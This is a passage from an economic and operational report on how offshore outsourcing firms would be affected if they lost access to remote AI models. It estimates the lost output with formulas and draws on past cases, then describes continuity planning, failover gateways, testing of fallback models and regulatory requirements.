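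Belarus probably had the largest proportional loss. Its computer services exports fell from about $3.2 billion in 2021 to under $2 billion in 2023. Clients did not want to keep projects in a country that had let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory, and many programmers had already left after the disputed 2020 election.

Moving solved the access problem for most of these workers because the restrictions were based on location. A Russian engineer who settled in Belgrade or Yerevan could use GitHub and American cloud services again. Moving would not have helped against the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which was based on citizenship.

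### Are AI models like the software that Russia lost?

Losing access to a remote AI model is best compared with losing a cloud service, since a remote model leaves nothing on the customer's computer. Subscription software falls between cloud services and software that runs entirely on the customer's computer. Adobe's programs run on the user's machine but check in with the company's servers, and they usually work for another 14 days if they cannot connect, according to TechPowerUp. The times in the last column below are rough estimates for a company of a few thousand people, assuming that another supplier is willing to serve it.

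| Product | What works after a cutoff | What else the customer loses | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting system on its own servers | Everything, for years | Updates, support, new licence keys | One to three years |
| Design program on subscription | Everything, for about two weeks | Files kept online | Months, with retraining |
| Email run by the supplier | Nothing | Years of messages | Days for new mail |
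| Model run by the supplier | Nothing | Any version adapted for the customer | Hours to weeks |
| Open-weight model on its own computers | Everything | Later versions | Not needed at first |

Russia had almost two years between SAP's announcement and the end of support, but a call centre that relies on a remote model would have no such period. In that respect, a model cutoff would be more severe than past withdrawals of installed software.

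An AI model is much easier to replace than an accounting system, though. An accounting system contains a company's records, its approval rules and links to dozens of other programs, and staff have organised their work around it. A model normally holds none of this, and several competing models can do the same work. The customer's documents usually stay in its own systems, so a back office can change the model that reads its invoices without moving the invoices.

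Russian firms have found a usable substitute for Western chatbots much faster than for SAP, though the substitutes trail the best American models. American model providers did not serve Russia even before the EU ban, but Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber both had chatbots available within a year of ChatGPT's release. T-Bank, another Russian bank, built its models on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

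Some uses of AI look more like accounting software, which is slow to replace. A provider may have spent months writing instructions for one model, and its client may insist on testing a replacement. An agent that works through many steps in other programs depends on how its particular model behaves, and a different model may fail in places that nobody has tested. If the supplier also holds a version adapted on the provider's data, the provider loses that version along with its account. Replacing the model in such a system could take as long as moving to a new design program.

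A service is easy to replace only if another supplier is willing to sell it. The Amsterdam bank needed email, storage and software licences, which dozens of companies provide, but it went bankrupt without finding replacements because other suppliers feared the same sanctions. An offshore firm can switch to a competitor the same day if a single model provider closes its account, but competitors will probably refuse it too if the firm itself is on a sanctions list.

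## How much would a loss of access cost?

A provider that does half its work with AI would lose roughly an eighth of its output if the AI disappeared. It would lose far less if it kept a good fallback model ready to take over. An 18-day loss of access, like the withdrawal of June 2026, would cost such a firm well under 1 per cent of a year's output. Its profit could fall much more, because it would still have to pay wages and may owe its clients discounts. For a whole economy, the cost depends mainly on how easily firms can replace the missing AI, and much less on how much they spend on AI.

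### The loss at one firm

Suppose a service firm's staff work 100 hours, 50 of them with AI, and AI raises output in those 50 hours by 30 per cent. If an hour without AI produces one unit of work, the staff produce 50 + 65 = 115 units. If the firm loses access to AI, they produce 100 units, so output falls by 13 per cent.

In the general formula, s is the share of hours worked with AI, g is the productivity gain in those hours, and f is the part of the gain that a fallback model preserves:

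output lost = s·g·(1 − f) / (1 + s·g)

In the example, s is 0.5, g is 0.3 and f is 0. If a fallback preserves 80 per cent of the gain, the staff produce 112 units and the loss is 2.6 per cent. Losing access for 18 days affects about 5 per cent of a year, so the annual loss is 0.64 per cent without the fallback and 0.13 per cent with it.

If every Philippine provider relied on AI this heavily, 18 days without it would cost the industry about $260 million of its $40 billion in revenue, or about $50 million with the fallback. The actual cost in June was surely much lower, because providers could still use older models.

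### Which inputs researchers have measured

The gain g is the best known of the three. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports an average gain of 15 per cent for support agents. That average includes chats in which the AI assistant suggested nothing, so it measures s·g directly, and it happens to equal the product in the example. For programmers, *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) cites trials in which AI assistants raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter.

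*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found a much larger gain among more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Those with AI earned 81 per cent more basic pay per minute. Each task paid a fixed sum, so this figure measures how much faster they worked.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by contrast, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well and were slower with AI than without it. Losing access would have raised such a team's output, but coding tools have improved greatly since then.

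ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal and found that the ban cut the Italians' output of code by 6.4 per cent. The figure covers everyone in the sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT.

| Work | Gain with AI | Output lost without AI |
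|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 15% | 13%, by calculation |
| Programming (trials cited by Wu) | About 25% | 20%, by calculation |
| Consulting, data analysis, management (Merali) | 81% | 45%, by calculation |
| Open-source programming in Italy, 2023 (Bonabi and colleagues) | Not measured separately | 6.4%, observed |

The calculated losses assume that staff return to their old pace, but staff may keep some of what they learned from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when the assistant was down and found that agents still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first used it. The effect grew with months of exposure, and agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such gain. The estimates are rough because outages were rare. They also compare agents with their own pace before AI, and new recruits who have always had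 AI have no such earlier pace.

Merali's trial allows an estimate of f. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8 per cent, so a worker who goes back to a model one year older would work at 92 per cent of the newer speed. Multiplying 1.81 by 0.92 gives 1.67, so the worker keeps 0.67 of a gain of 0.81, or 82 per cent. Setting f at 0.8 is reasonable for a fallback about a year behind. The estimate applies best to analysis and writing, because the gain in speed on tasks that involved several steps in other programs was small and could have been chance.

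The share of hours worked with AI, s, is mostly an assumption, since providers don't publish it. TCS plans to give Claude to about 8 per cent of its staff. Even if those staff used it for every hour of their work and produced 30 per cent more with it, losing it would reduce the company's output by 2.3 per cent. Losing other AI tools as well would make the reduction larger.

Time saved is also an imperfect guide to output. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between the time people saved with AI and the extra work they produced was 0.008, practically zero. An office whose staff spend the saved time on other things could lose its AI without clients noticing much. Clients of a call centre that monitors every minute would probably notice more, because its staff have no such slack.

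### Short outages and long ones

In an earlier study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) looked at only the first four days of the Italian ban and found no significant effect on output overall. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the effect takes longer to appear because software work runs in cycles of design, coding and testing.

More recent evidence shows a much faster reaction. Wu collected records of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with releases of new automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new program fell by about a third. It was still a third lower two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded as usual.

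A fall of a third is more than the formula predicts for a gain of a quarter, even if programmers use AI for every hour of their work. The programmers probably waited for the service to return instead of writing the code by hand. Wu can't tell which operators used AI, but their other contracts showed no similar drop.

Offshore software teams would probably react the same way. Software they had already written with AI would keep working, but new releases would be late. An office that uses a model to read each claim as it arrives would be worse off, because the model is part of the daily process.

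### Penalties and work that nobody can do by hand

Lost output cuts profit sharply because costs barely fall. For example, a provider might normally bill $100 a month and earn $20 of profit. If it loses 13 per cent of its output for a month, it bills $87 but still pays $80 in wages and other costs, so its profit falls to $7. A 10 per cent discount for missed service levels would take another $8.70 and leave it with a $1.70 loss.

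Call centres that lost access to AI could miss their targets even with a good fallback. A centre with 100 agents taking six-minute calls might have to answer 80 per cent of them within 20 seconds. According to Erlang C, the standard queueing formula, it just meets this target when calls occupy 92 per cent of the agents' time. If each call takes 15 per cent longer without AI, the centre needs 106 agents merely to keep up, so with 100 the queue grows until callers hang up. With the fallback, calls take only 2.7 per cent longer, but the share answered within 20 seconds still drops to about 66 per cent.

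Some work would stop altogether. Anthropic estimates that 18 per cent of software requests to Claude came from users who could not have done the task alone. If half of a team's hours involve AI and 18 per cent of those hours become idle, the loss in the example rises from 13 to 21 per cent. Managers could reduce this loss by giving people other work, if there is any.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea, half of them graduate students or junior staff, who gave up AI for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, some accepted lower quality, and some underestimated how long the work would take. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The researchers chose people who depended heavily on AI, so the study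 shows how losing access can disrupt work, but not how common such disruption is.

Programmers who use agents may cope better than this without them. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. They worked in more programming languages after adopting it, and the increase remained when the researchers excluded code changes that listed Claude as co-author. Some of the remaining changes may have involved AI, because developers can delete that label.

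### From one firm to an economy

Adding up individual firms ignores what they can do for each other. When one provider loses its tools, a competitor with a different model can take over some of the work. Economists summarise these possibilities in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [(1 − a) + a·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output and E is the amount of AI service available, both equal to 1 in normal times. AI's share of costs is a. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs replace AI. When σ is 0, production uses inputs in fixed proportions, so nothing can replace lost AI. When σ is 0.2, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of AI makes firms use about 2 per cent less of it relative to other inputs.

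If AI accounts for 1 per cent of costs, half of the service disappears and σ is 0.2, output falls by 3.4 per cent. The exponent on E is −4, and 0.5 to the power of −4 is 16, so the bracket comes to 0.99 + 0.01 × 16 = 1.15. Raising that to the power of −0.25 gives 0.966.

| σ | Half the AI lost, AI 1% of costs | Half the AI lost, AI 2% of costs | A fifth of the AI lost, AI 1% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
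| 1 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Doubling the AI bill at most doubles the loss, while halving σ, the elasticity of substitution, from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies it by five. At a σ of 0, the size of the bill doesn't affect the loss. A back office might spend 1 per cent of its budget on a model that reads every invoice. If nobody else can read them, losing half of the model's capacity leaves half of the clerks, desks and accounting software idle, and losing all of it stops the office's output. If clerks can read the invoices themselves, the office loses little more than the money the model was saving it.

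Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI services. It is probably close to zero in the first hour of a cutoff and much higher after some weeks, once firms have tested other models and moved staff.

The formula also fails when all the AI disappears. For any σ of 1 or less, it predicts that output falls to zero, but these industries operated without language models until 2022. The firm model gives a more sensible limit of 13 per cent on the fall in output, if every provider resembles the one in the example and its staff can still work without AI. An 18 per cent fall from losing half the AI is therefore plausible only if many firms can no longer work without it.

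### What happened when Germany lost Russian gas

In March 2022, Germany was debating whether it could do without Russian gas, which made up about 55 per cent of its supply. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) applied the CES method to this question in *What if?*. They assumed that other suppliers and a switch to coal in power stations would reduce the shortfall to 30 per cent of consumption. To be cautious, they used a short-run elasticity of 0.1, although studies of past price changes mostly put it between 0.15 and 0.25.

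Their detailed model of 30 industries and 40 countries estimated a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of GDP, and the simpler formula estimated a loss of up to 2.2 per cent. After adding a margin for effects the models left out, such as falling demand and financial trouble, they predicted a loss of 0.5 to 3 per cent. Studies for trade unions and business groups predicted 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible.

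Russia cut its gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped sending gas through the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 was about 20 per cent below its usual level. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. The formula gives a fall in output of 20 per cent with a σ of 0, and 2.7 per cent with a σ of 0.05.

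The forecast was much better than rival forecasts, although Moll and Schularick were judging their own earlier work. GDP figures can't show how the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Substitution helped, but so did good luck and the months companies had to prepare.

Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, pointed out that such predictions assume governments leave price signals and incentives intact. High gas prices directed gas to the users who needed it most and gave everyone else a reason to save. A legal ban on foreign users would remove that mechanism, so a hospital's support line in Manila could not regain access to a model by outbidding a marketing agency.

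The German result is also less reassuring for a single industry than for a country. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by nearly 20 per cent, while other industries hardly suffered, partly because they imported the products that German chemical plants had stopped making. If offshore providers lost access to AI, they could be in the position of those plants, while their clients kept operating by buying the same services elsewhere.

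### A cutoff for everyone or only for foreigners

If everyone loses access to a model, as in June 2026, a provider in Pune slows down, but so do its competitors in Ohio, and the client has little reason to move the work. If only foreigners lose access, the competitors in Ohio keep their tools, and the client has more reason to move the work to them.

In the invented example used earlier, a support agent costs $3,500 a month in the United States and $2,400 offshore. If both agents have AI, the client saves 31 per cent by going offshore. If only the American agent keeps an assistant that raises output by 15 per cent, the American cost for the same work falls to $3,043 and the saving shrinks to 21 per cent, which would probably still be enough to keep the client offshore.

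The offshore price advantage disappears when AI raises output at home by 46 per cent, because the home price of $3,500 is 46 per cent more than the offshore price of $2,400. The threshold is 25 per cent for contracts that save the client 20 per cent, and 67 per cent for those that save 40 per cent. Support agents' measured gains are below all three thresholds, programmers' gains match the lowest, and the gains in Merali's trial are above the highest. A ban on foreign users would therefore threaten analysis and consulting from Bengaluru sooner than telephone support from Cebu.

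A general cutoff could bring offshore providers some work, because it would also stop their clients' automation. Suppose an American retailer's voice system handles 50,000 calls a month, and 50 agents in Manila handle another 50,000 with an AI assistant. If both tools lose the model they depend on, the retailer needs people for all 100,000 calls, but the 50 agents can manage only about 43,500. The provider gains if it can quickly find more agents, perhaps by recalling people on floating status. Otherwise it can't serve the extra callers and may miss its targets for the calls it already had.

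### How protection against replacement increases the loss

In the simple firm model, using AI never makes a provider worse off. It produces 115 units when the AI works and 100 when it doesn't, the same as without AI. The danger comes from how the provider uses the gain. If it keeps its staff and takes on more work, it has people to reassign when the AI fails, but also more commitments to meet. If it dismisses staff, it can no longer do even the original amount of work by hand.

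The call centre that cut its staff from 100 agents to 80 has a strong reason to take that risk. At $2.10 a call, the smaller payroll adds $34,000 a month to its profit, or $408,000 a year, before the cost of the assistant. In an 18-day cutoff, it would lose about $25,000 in billing and owe about $10,000 in discounts at 10 per cent. Cutting the staff would be profitable even if this happened every year.

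Losing the contract is a far bigger danger. The centre earns $888,000 a year from it, so the staff cuts are worthwhile unless a yearly cutoff carries more than a 42 per cent chance that the client leaves for good. If the client takes three quarters of the savings at the next renewal, the provider keeps only $102,000 a year and that threshold falls to 12 per cent. The provider would still bear nearly all of the cost of losing access to the model.

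Keeping all 100 agents is not a safe alternative, because a competitor with 80 could win the contract on price long before any cutoff.

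## How can a firm keep working when a model disappears?

The call centre with 80 agents can't afford to rehire 20 people in case its AI assistant stops working, but it can prepare more cheaply. Much of this is the business continuity planning that companies already do for fires, typhoons and power cuts. The unfamiliar part is choosing a fallback model and proving that it can do the main model's job.

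### Deciding what has to come back first

A continuity plan ranks the firm's services and sets a recovery time objective for each, meaning the longest the service may stay down. The client's contract is a good starting point for setting these objectives. Suppose a call centre that runs day and night must answer 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. It normally manages 85 per cent, but only 40 per cent without its AI assistant. If a fraction x of its calls arrive during an outage, the average is 85(1 − x) + 40x, which is at least 80 when x is no more than one ninth. The centre can therefore meet the target with an outage of a little over three days if the client measures it monthly, but only 2 hours and 40 minutes if the client measures it daily.

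The centre should aim well below these limits because it will have other bad days. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Service | Longest outage | Fallback | If the fallback fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call centre** | | | |
| Automated voice line | 5 minutes | Second model | Human agents, with call-backs for simple questions |
| Suggested replies | 2 hours | Second model | Saved replies and a searchable copy of the client's rules |
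| Call summaries | 1 day | Second model | Agents type short notes |
| Quality checks on recordings | 1 week | None needed at first | Supervisors listen to a sample |
| **Software team** | | | |
| Repairs to a client's live system | 1 hour | Second coding assistant | An engineer who knows the system |
| Release due this week | 1 day | Second coding assistant | A smaller release, agreed with the client |
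| New features | 1 week | Second coding assistant | Start with tasks that staff can do by hand |

The call centre's plan is mostly about staffing. Lengthening shifts from eight hours to ten would make up for the 20 missing agents, but staff could hardly keep that up for 18 days. The centre also needs to agree with the client on which calls to answer first, so that a report of a stolen bank card is handled before a question about opening hours.

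A software team should make sure that an engineer or another AI assistant can take over half-finished work. For example, while an AI agent is changing a payment system, the team should keep the instructions, the changes so far and the test results in its own storage. Managers should also list the systems that nobody on the team can maintain without AI, for instance because they are written in a programming language that none of the engineers know well.

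The firm then has to rehearse the switch to its fallback. It can turn off the main model for one team on a quiet day, time the change, and count the calls or repairs the team completes. Asking staff how they would cope is less reliable, since some of the South Koreans who gave up AI for four days had misjudged how long their work would take without it.

If the client owns the AI account, the offshore firm usually can't install a fallback. A programmer in Pune who works inside an American bank's systems has to use whatever the bank provides, so the firm can only ask the bank for its plan and train staff to follow it.

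### How a gateway switches between models

Firms that run their own AI services can put a gateway between their programs and the models. A gateway is a program that receives every request and decides which model should answer it. A request for a summary of an insurance claim might go through these steps:

1. The claims program asks the gateway for a "claim summary" without naming a model.
2. The gateway looks up that job and finds an ordered list of models the insurer has approved. For each model it has a stored prompt (the written instructions) and tool definitions, which describe the other programs the model may use, such as a policy search.
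3. The gateway removes any model that would break a restriction, for example a rule that this client's data must stay in Europe.
4. It converts the request to the format of the first remaining model, adds the right account key and sends it, along with the conversation so far.
5. If the model returns an error or takes too long, the gateway tries the next one.
6. It checks that the answer has the right form, records which model wrote it and passes it back.

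The gateway also needs health checks. It might track the last 50 requests to each model and stop using a model for five minutes once a fifth of them have failed. It would then send the model a few test requests and gradually restore its full traffic. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026), an industry report on switching between suppliers of other online services, reports that old measurements can make a failing supplier look healthy, and that a supplier can handle a few test requests but fail again under full load.

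A gateway should move work back to a recovered model gradually, because the recovery may not last. Google's Gemini chatbot began failing for some users at about 10:10 GMT on 10 June 2026, appeared to recover at 17:25, and got worse again from 21:15 to 23:15, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes (2026). A gateway that had moved everything back at 17:25 would have needed to switch again within four hours.

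Retrying too quickly can prolong a short fault. In *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 test agents hit a momentary fault and all retried at the same fixed interval. Together they exceeded the model provider's request limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual fix is to lengthen the wait after each attempt and add a random delay so that the agents don't retry together.

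Other gateway faults trigger no alert. Pandey and Singh found that when two requests in one conversation arrived at the same time, the second could overwrite the first in the stored history. The model then answered without part of the conversation, and every request still counted as a success. In another fault, the gateway merged instructions meant for two tools into one unreadable message.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in mid-conversation. When the gateway forwarded the whole conversation to the fallback model, the fallback remembered an earlier fact 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with almost never under the "standard" method. This result needs care because Pandey and Singh work at Metriqual, a company that runs a gateway of this kind, and they built the standard method to forward only the customer's last message. Many programs send the full conversation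 with every request, and a gateway that passes the request on unchanged loses none of it. Firms that let the model provider store their conversations do face this danger, because they lose the history along with the account.

### Testing the fallback

The most detailed account of a model replacement in this industry comes from Verint, an American company that makes call-centre software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a successor to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was about to retire. Verint used the model in a system that finds answers in a client's documents for agents during calls. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six world regions.

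Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and data location. This removed many candidates before any test of quality and left eleven. The company then dropped two open-weight OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the structured format that the rest of the software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same fault, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt fixed it.

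The remaining models answered questions from two public collections and from 51 examples of Verint's own. Three people graded a sample of 146 answers, and the researchers used those grades to estimate how often an automatic grader was wrong. They counted "I don't know" separately, because an agent can recover from that more easily than from a confident mistake. Verint rejected three models because it couldn't be confident that they were better than the old one, and a fourth for being too slow. The company chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

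A smaller firm can copy the method with its own past cases, but the number of cases limits what it can learn. If a fallback model gets 90 per cent of answers right, a test with 50 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one with 400 cases has a margin of about 3. A 50-case test is enough to catch a model that can't produce the right form, but too small to show whether it is slightly worse at reading claims.

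### What breaks after a switch

Ordinary written instructions transfer fairly well between models. Casey and colleagues found that a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked surprisingly well on other models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on a reasoning task with 400 questions. When a model used a prompt tuned for a different model, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 per cent compared with its normal prompt. Heavily compressed prompts transfer less reliably. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers had six models shorten the examples in their prompts, and only two models' versions worked on all five others.

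Switching in the middle of a conversation has less predictable effects. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, most of whom work at the British bank NatWest, tested this in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). They paired nine models in every combination, with one model conducting the conversation and another writing the last reply. On a test of following instructions, the success rate after a switch ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when the second model handled the whole conversation.

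Gains were largest when a strong model started the conversation and a weak one finished it, apparently because the weak model copied the format of the earlier replies. This is encouraging because the fallback in an emergency is often the weaker model. Khraishi and colleagues advise firms to replay old conversations through the fallback before relying on it, since the result depends on the pair of models.

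When a firm switches models, tools cause more trouble than the wording of prompts. Two models may both be able to search a customer's account, but one may prompt for the account number while the other fills in a made-up one. The replacement may also reject a setting that the old model accepted, so changing the model's name in the program isn't enough.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured the repair work by examining changes to open-source software on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models.

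| Type of program | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a version trained further on the firm's data | 14 | 693 |

Some programs fail without anyone noticing. In one of Kim's examples, an app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. An insurance program with a similar fault might approve every claim, so step 6 of the gateway's work should include watching for suspiciously uniform answers.

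Getting permission to use a replacement model may take longer than switching to it. A contract may require personal records to stay in one country, and the replacement model may not be available there. Of Verint's five finalists, only Qwen3-32B was available in all four of the non-American regions that Casey and colleagues list. The client may also want to test the replacement model, so a call centre that asks for approval on the day of the outage will probably miss its recovery times.

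### How often do models fail, and how many firms are ready?

Short outages have become common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which American users' complaints about an AI service were more than ten times the usual number, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). It found 6 such days across four services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Rapid growth probably exaggerates Claude's total, because a service with many new users gets more complaints from the same fault.

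Model providers' own incident reports give even larger figures. Anthropic reported 55 incidents in February 2026, according to Tomas (2026), the founder of IsDown, which sells outage alerts. They lasted 307 minutes on average, or about 281 hours in total, which is 42 per cent of the month. IsDown also reports that OpenAI had 22 incidents in December 2025, lasting 183 hours in total, about a quarter of the month. Most of these incidents affected only one model or feature, some may have overlapped, and providers that report their faults more fully have higher totals. Incidents are still frequent enough that a gateway could pay for itself even if no government ever ordered access to be cut off.

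Few programs seem ready to switch models. Kim matched 5,139 program changes with official retirement notices, though a manual check suggested that only 62 per cent of them were real moves away from a retired model. In 94 per cent of the changes, programmers had to edit the program itself because it contained the model's name. Only 3 per cent of the programs already had a gateway or something similar. Among changes that named the new model, 8 per cent moved to another company's model and 16 per cent added a second company alongside the first.

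Kim estimates that 82 per cent of the changes also came late, after the model had shut down, even though its provider had announced the date. People who read a sample classed only 40 per cent of the late changes as repairs to a live fault, so not all of those programs were broken. Programs with a gateway needed a smaller fix but were changed about as late as the others. The study covers public code, including hobby projects, so a large bank's systems are probably better maintained. But it also leaves out every program that nobody repaired.

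Longer notice helped projects move on time. They made 89 per cent of their moves away from Anthropic's models late, after notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with 13 per cent for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Kim also found that notices can go to the wrong person. The model provider emails whoever created the account key, and if that was a contractor, the client may hear nothing until requests start to fail. Offshore developers often fill this role, so a handover to the client should include the account's contact address.

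The large Indian companies have agreements with several model providers, but that doesn't mean a particular client's system can switch between their models. Satish Viswanathan, a former managing director at Accenture India, said in Moneycontrol's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) that firms may now have to test each use on several models and redesign their prompts. Prashant Yadav of the consultancy Amrop India told the same outlet that most current work doesn't need the newest models. An analyst quoted by Business Today partly disagreed, saying that many projects depend on early access to advanced ones. Yadav's view fits claims processing and customer support, where Verint improved its results with a fairly small model. Complex programming is more likely to suffer without the newest models.

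### When two suppliers are one risk

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failed within about an hour and a half of each other. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to be down together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Anthropic first reported errors at 6:23 am Pacific time, or 9:23 pm in Manila, when many agents with American clients were at work. All three companies had resolved their problems by 10:05 am, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

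SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, said its data centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to other companies that use it. One of them is Anthropic, which agreed in May to take more than 300 megawatts of capacity there, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic blamed only an infrastructure problem, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that no public information confirms a common cause. If the Memphis failure did cause both the Claude and Grok outages, a call centre with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup would have lost both, even though they come from competing suppliers.

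OpenAI's failure may have been a coincidence, since the company attributed it to a routing error. Some users suspected that people had rushed to ChatGPT when the other two stopped, but nobody has shown this.

The failure of a large cloud can cause the same problem. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, Americans filed more than 315,000 reports of trouble with online services, and Ookla found that such failures can spread to AI services. A firm that runs its gateway on Amazon's cloud could lose the gateway as well as the model. A second copy of the model in another data centre may not help if the fault is in the model's settings, because both copies may share them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents, and its categories include faulty model configuration as well as failed infrastructure.

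The right backup depends on which failure the firm wants to guard against. The next table uses the example of a firm in Pune that normally buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

| Backup | Anthropic's servers fail | US bars foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | US bars foreigners from all leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Claude model through Amazon's cloud | Often works | Fails | Fails |
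| Older Claude model | May fail too | Worked in June 2026 | Depends on the order |
| OpenAI's model | Usually works | Works | Fails |
| French model on French servers | Works | Works | Works |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own computers | Works | Works | Works |

A backup that works for one firm may fail when thousands of firms need it at once. Suppose three model providers share the market equally and each uses 80 per cent of its capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each of those faces demand of 120 per cent of its capacity and has to turn away one request in six. They could absorb everyone only if they normally ran at two thirds of capacity or less, and leaving that many computers idle is expensive.

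Each customer also has its own request limit, which model providers often raise as the customer spends more. An emergency account that the firm has never used may have a low limit. If 80 agents each trigger a suggestion every 15 seconds, they send 320 requests a minute, and an account limited to 50 a minute would serve fewer than one in six. Sending a small share of ordinary work to the fallback model every day raises the limit over time and shows whether the model still works. Reserved capacity is safer, but the firm pays for it even when it isn't used.

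### Running an open-weight model as the last resort

An open-weight model on the firm's own computers keeps working whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. The hardware it needs depends mainly on its size, because the memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 32 billion parameters stored at one byte each needs 32 gigabytes, plus working space for each request, so it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. Some of the strongest Chinese models have about a trillion parameters and, even at half a byte each, need 500 gigabytes and a server with eight of those chips.

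If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, two chips running all month, one of them as a spare, would cost $4,320, or about 2 per cent of the $210,000 that the call centre in the example bills. The eight-chip server would cost $17,280, or 8 per cent. A centre of that size can afford the small model, but the large one makes sense only if several clients share it. Both also need an engineer who can keep them running at night.

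A cheaper plan is to store the model's files and rent chips only in an emergency. The firm would then have to find chips when other firms are looking for them too. If it rents from an American cloud, an order restricting remote access might also cover the chips.

The quality gap between open-weight and closed models is small for routine work. In Verint's tests, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, by about 10 percentage points on the company's own questions and 6 on a public set. It was two to three points behind Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer model that Verint put in its highest price group. The gap matters more for long programming tasks. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) notes that India has fewer proven models of its own for advanced coding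 and complex work by agents. A year-old model would keep four fifths of the time savings in analysis and writing, but that may not hold for such work.

Clients' objections to Chinese models may be harder to overcome than the cost. Several governments, including Australia's, have barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices, and their contractors may prefer to avoid Chinese models altogether. Running the model locally keeps customer data out of China, which removes the most obvious danger. But some clients may still worry about hidden behaviour in the model or have contracts that forbid its use.

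Verint, an American company, accepted a Chinese model after its own risk review, so objections to Chinese models are not universal. Of the five open-weight models it tested, the two Chinese ones passed, while those from OpenAI and Google failed on format or quality. A client that ruled out Chinese models would therefore have left Verint without an open-weight fallback among the models it tested, though newer models might do better.

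### What regulators and standards require

Continuity rules mostly bind banks and insurers, which pass them on to their suppliers by contract. An offshore provider therefore has to follow the rules of its clients' countries as much as its own.

The Reserve Bank of India's April 2023 direction on IT outsourcing covers checks on suppliers, contract terms, concentration risk and subcontractors, according to the security company CyberNX. Banks must also prepare an exit from each arrangement, by lining up another supplier or planning to do the work themselves. In November 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued new outsourcing directions for commercial banks, which require a board-approved policy and list activities that banks may not outsource. Under the parallel directions for non-bank lenders, the board stays fully accountable for outsourced work, according to *RBI's Outsourcing Directions,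 2025* (Bhardwaj, 2025). A lender therefore remains responsible if its loan service fails because of a foreign model company.

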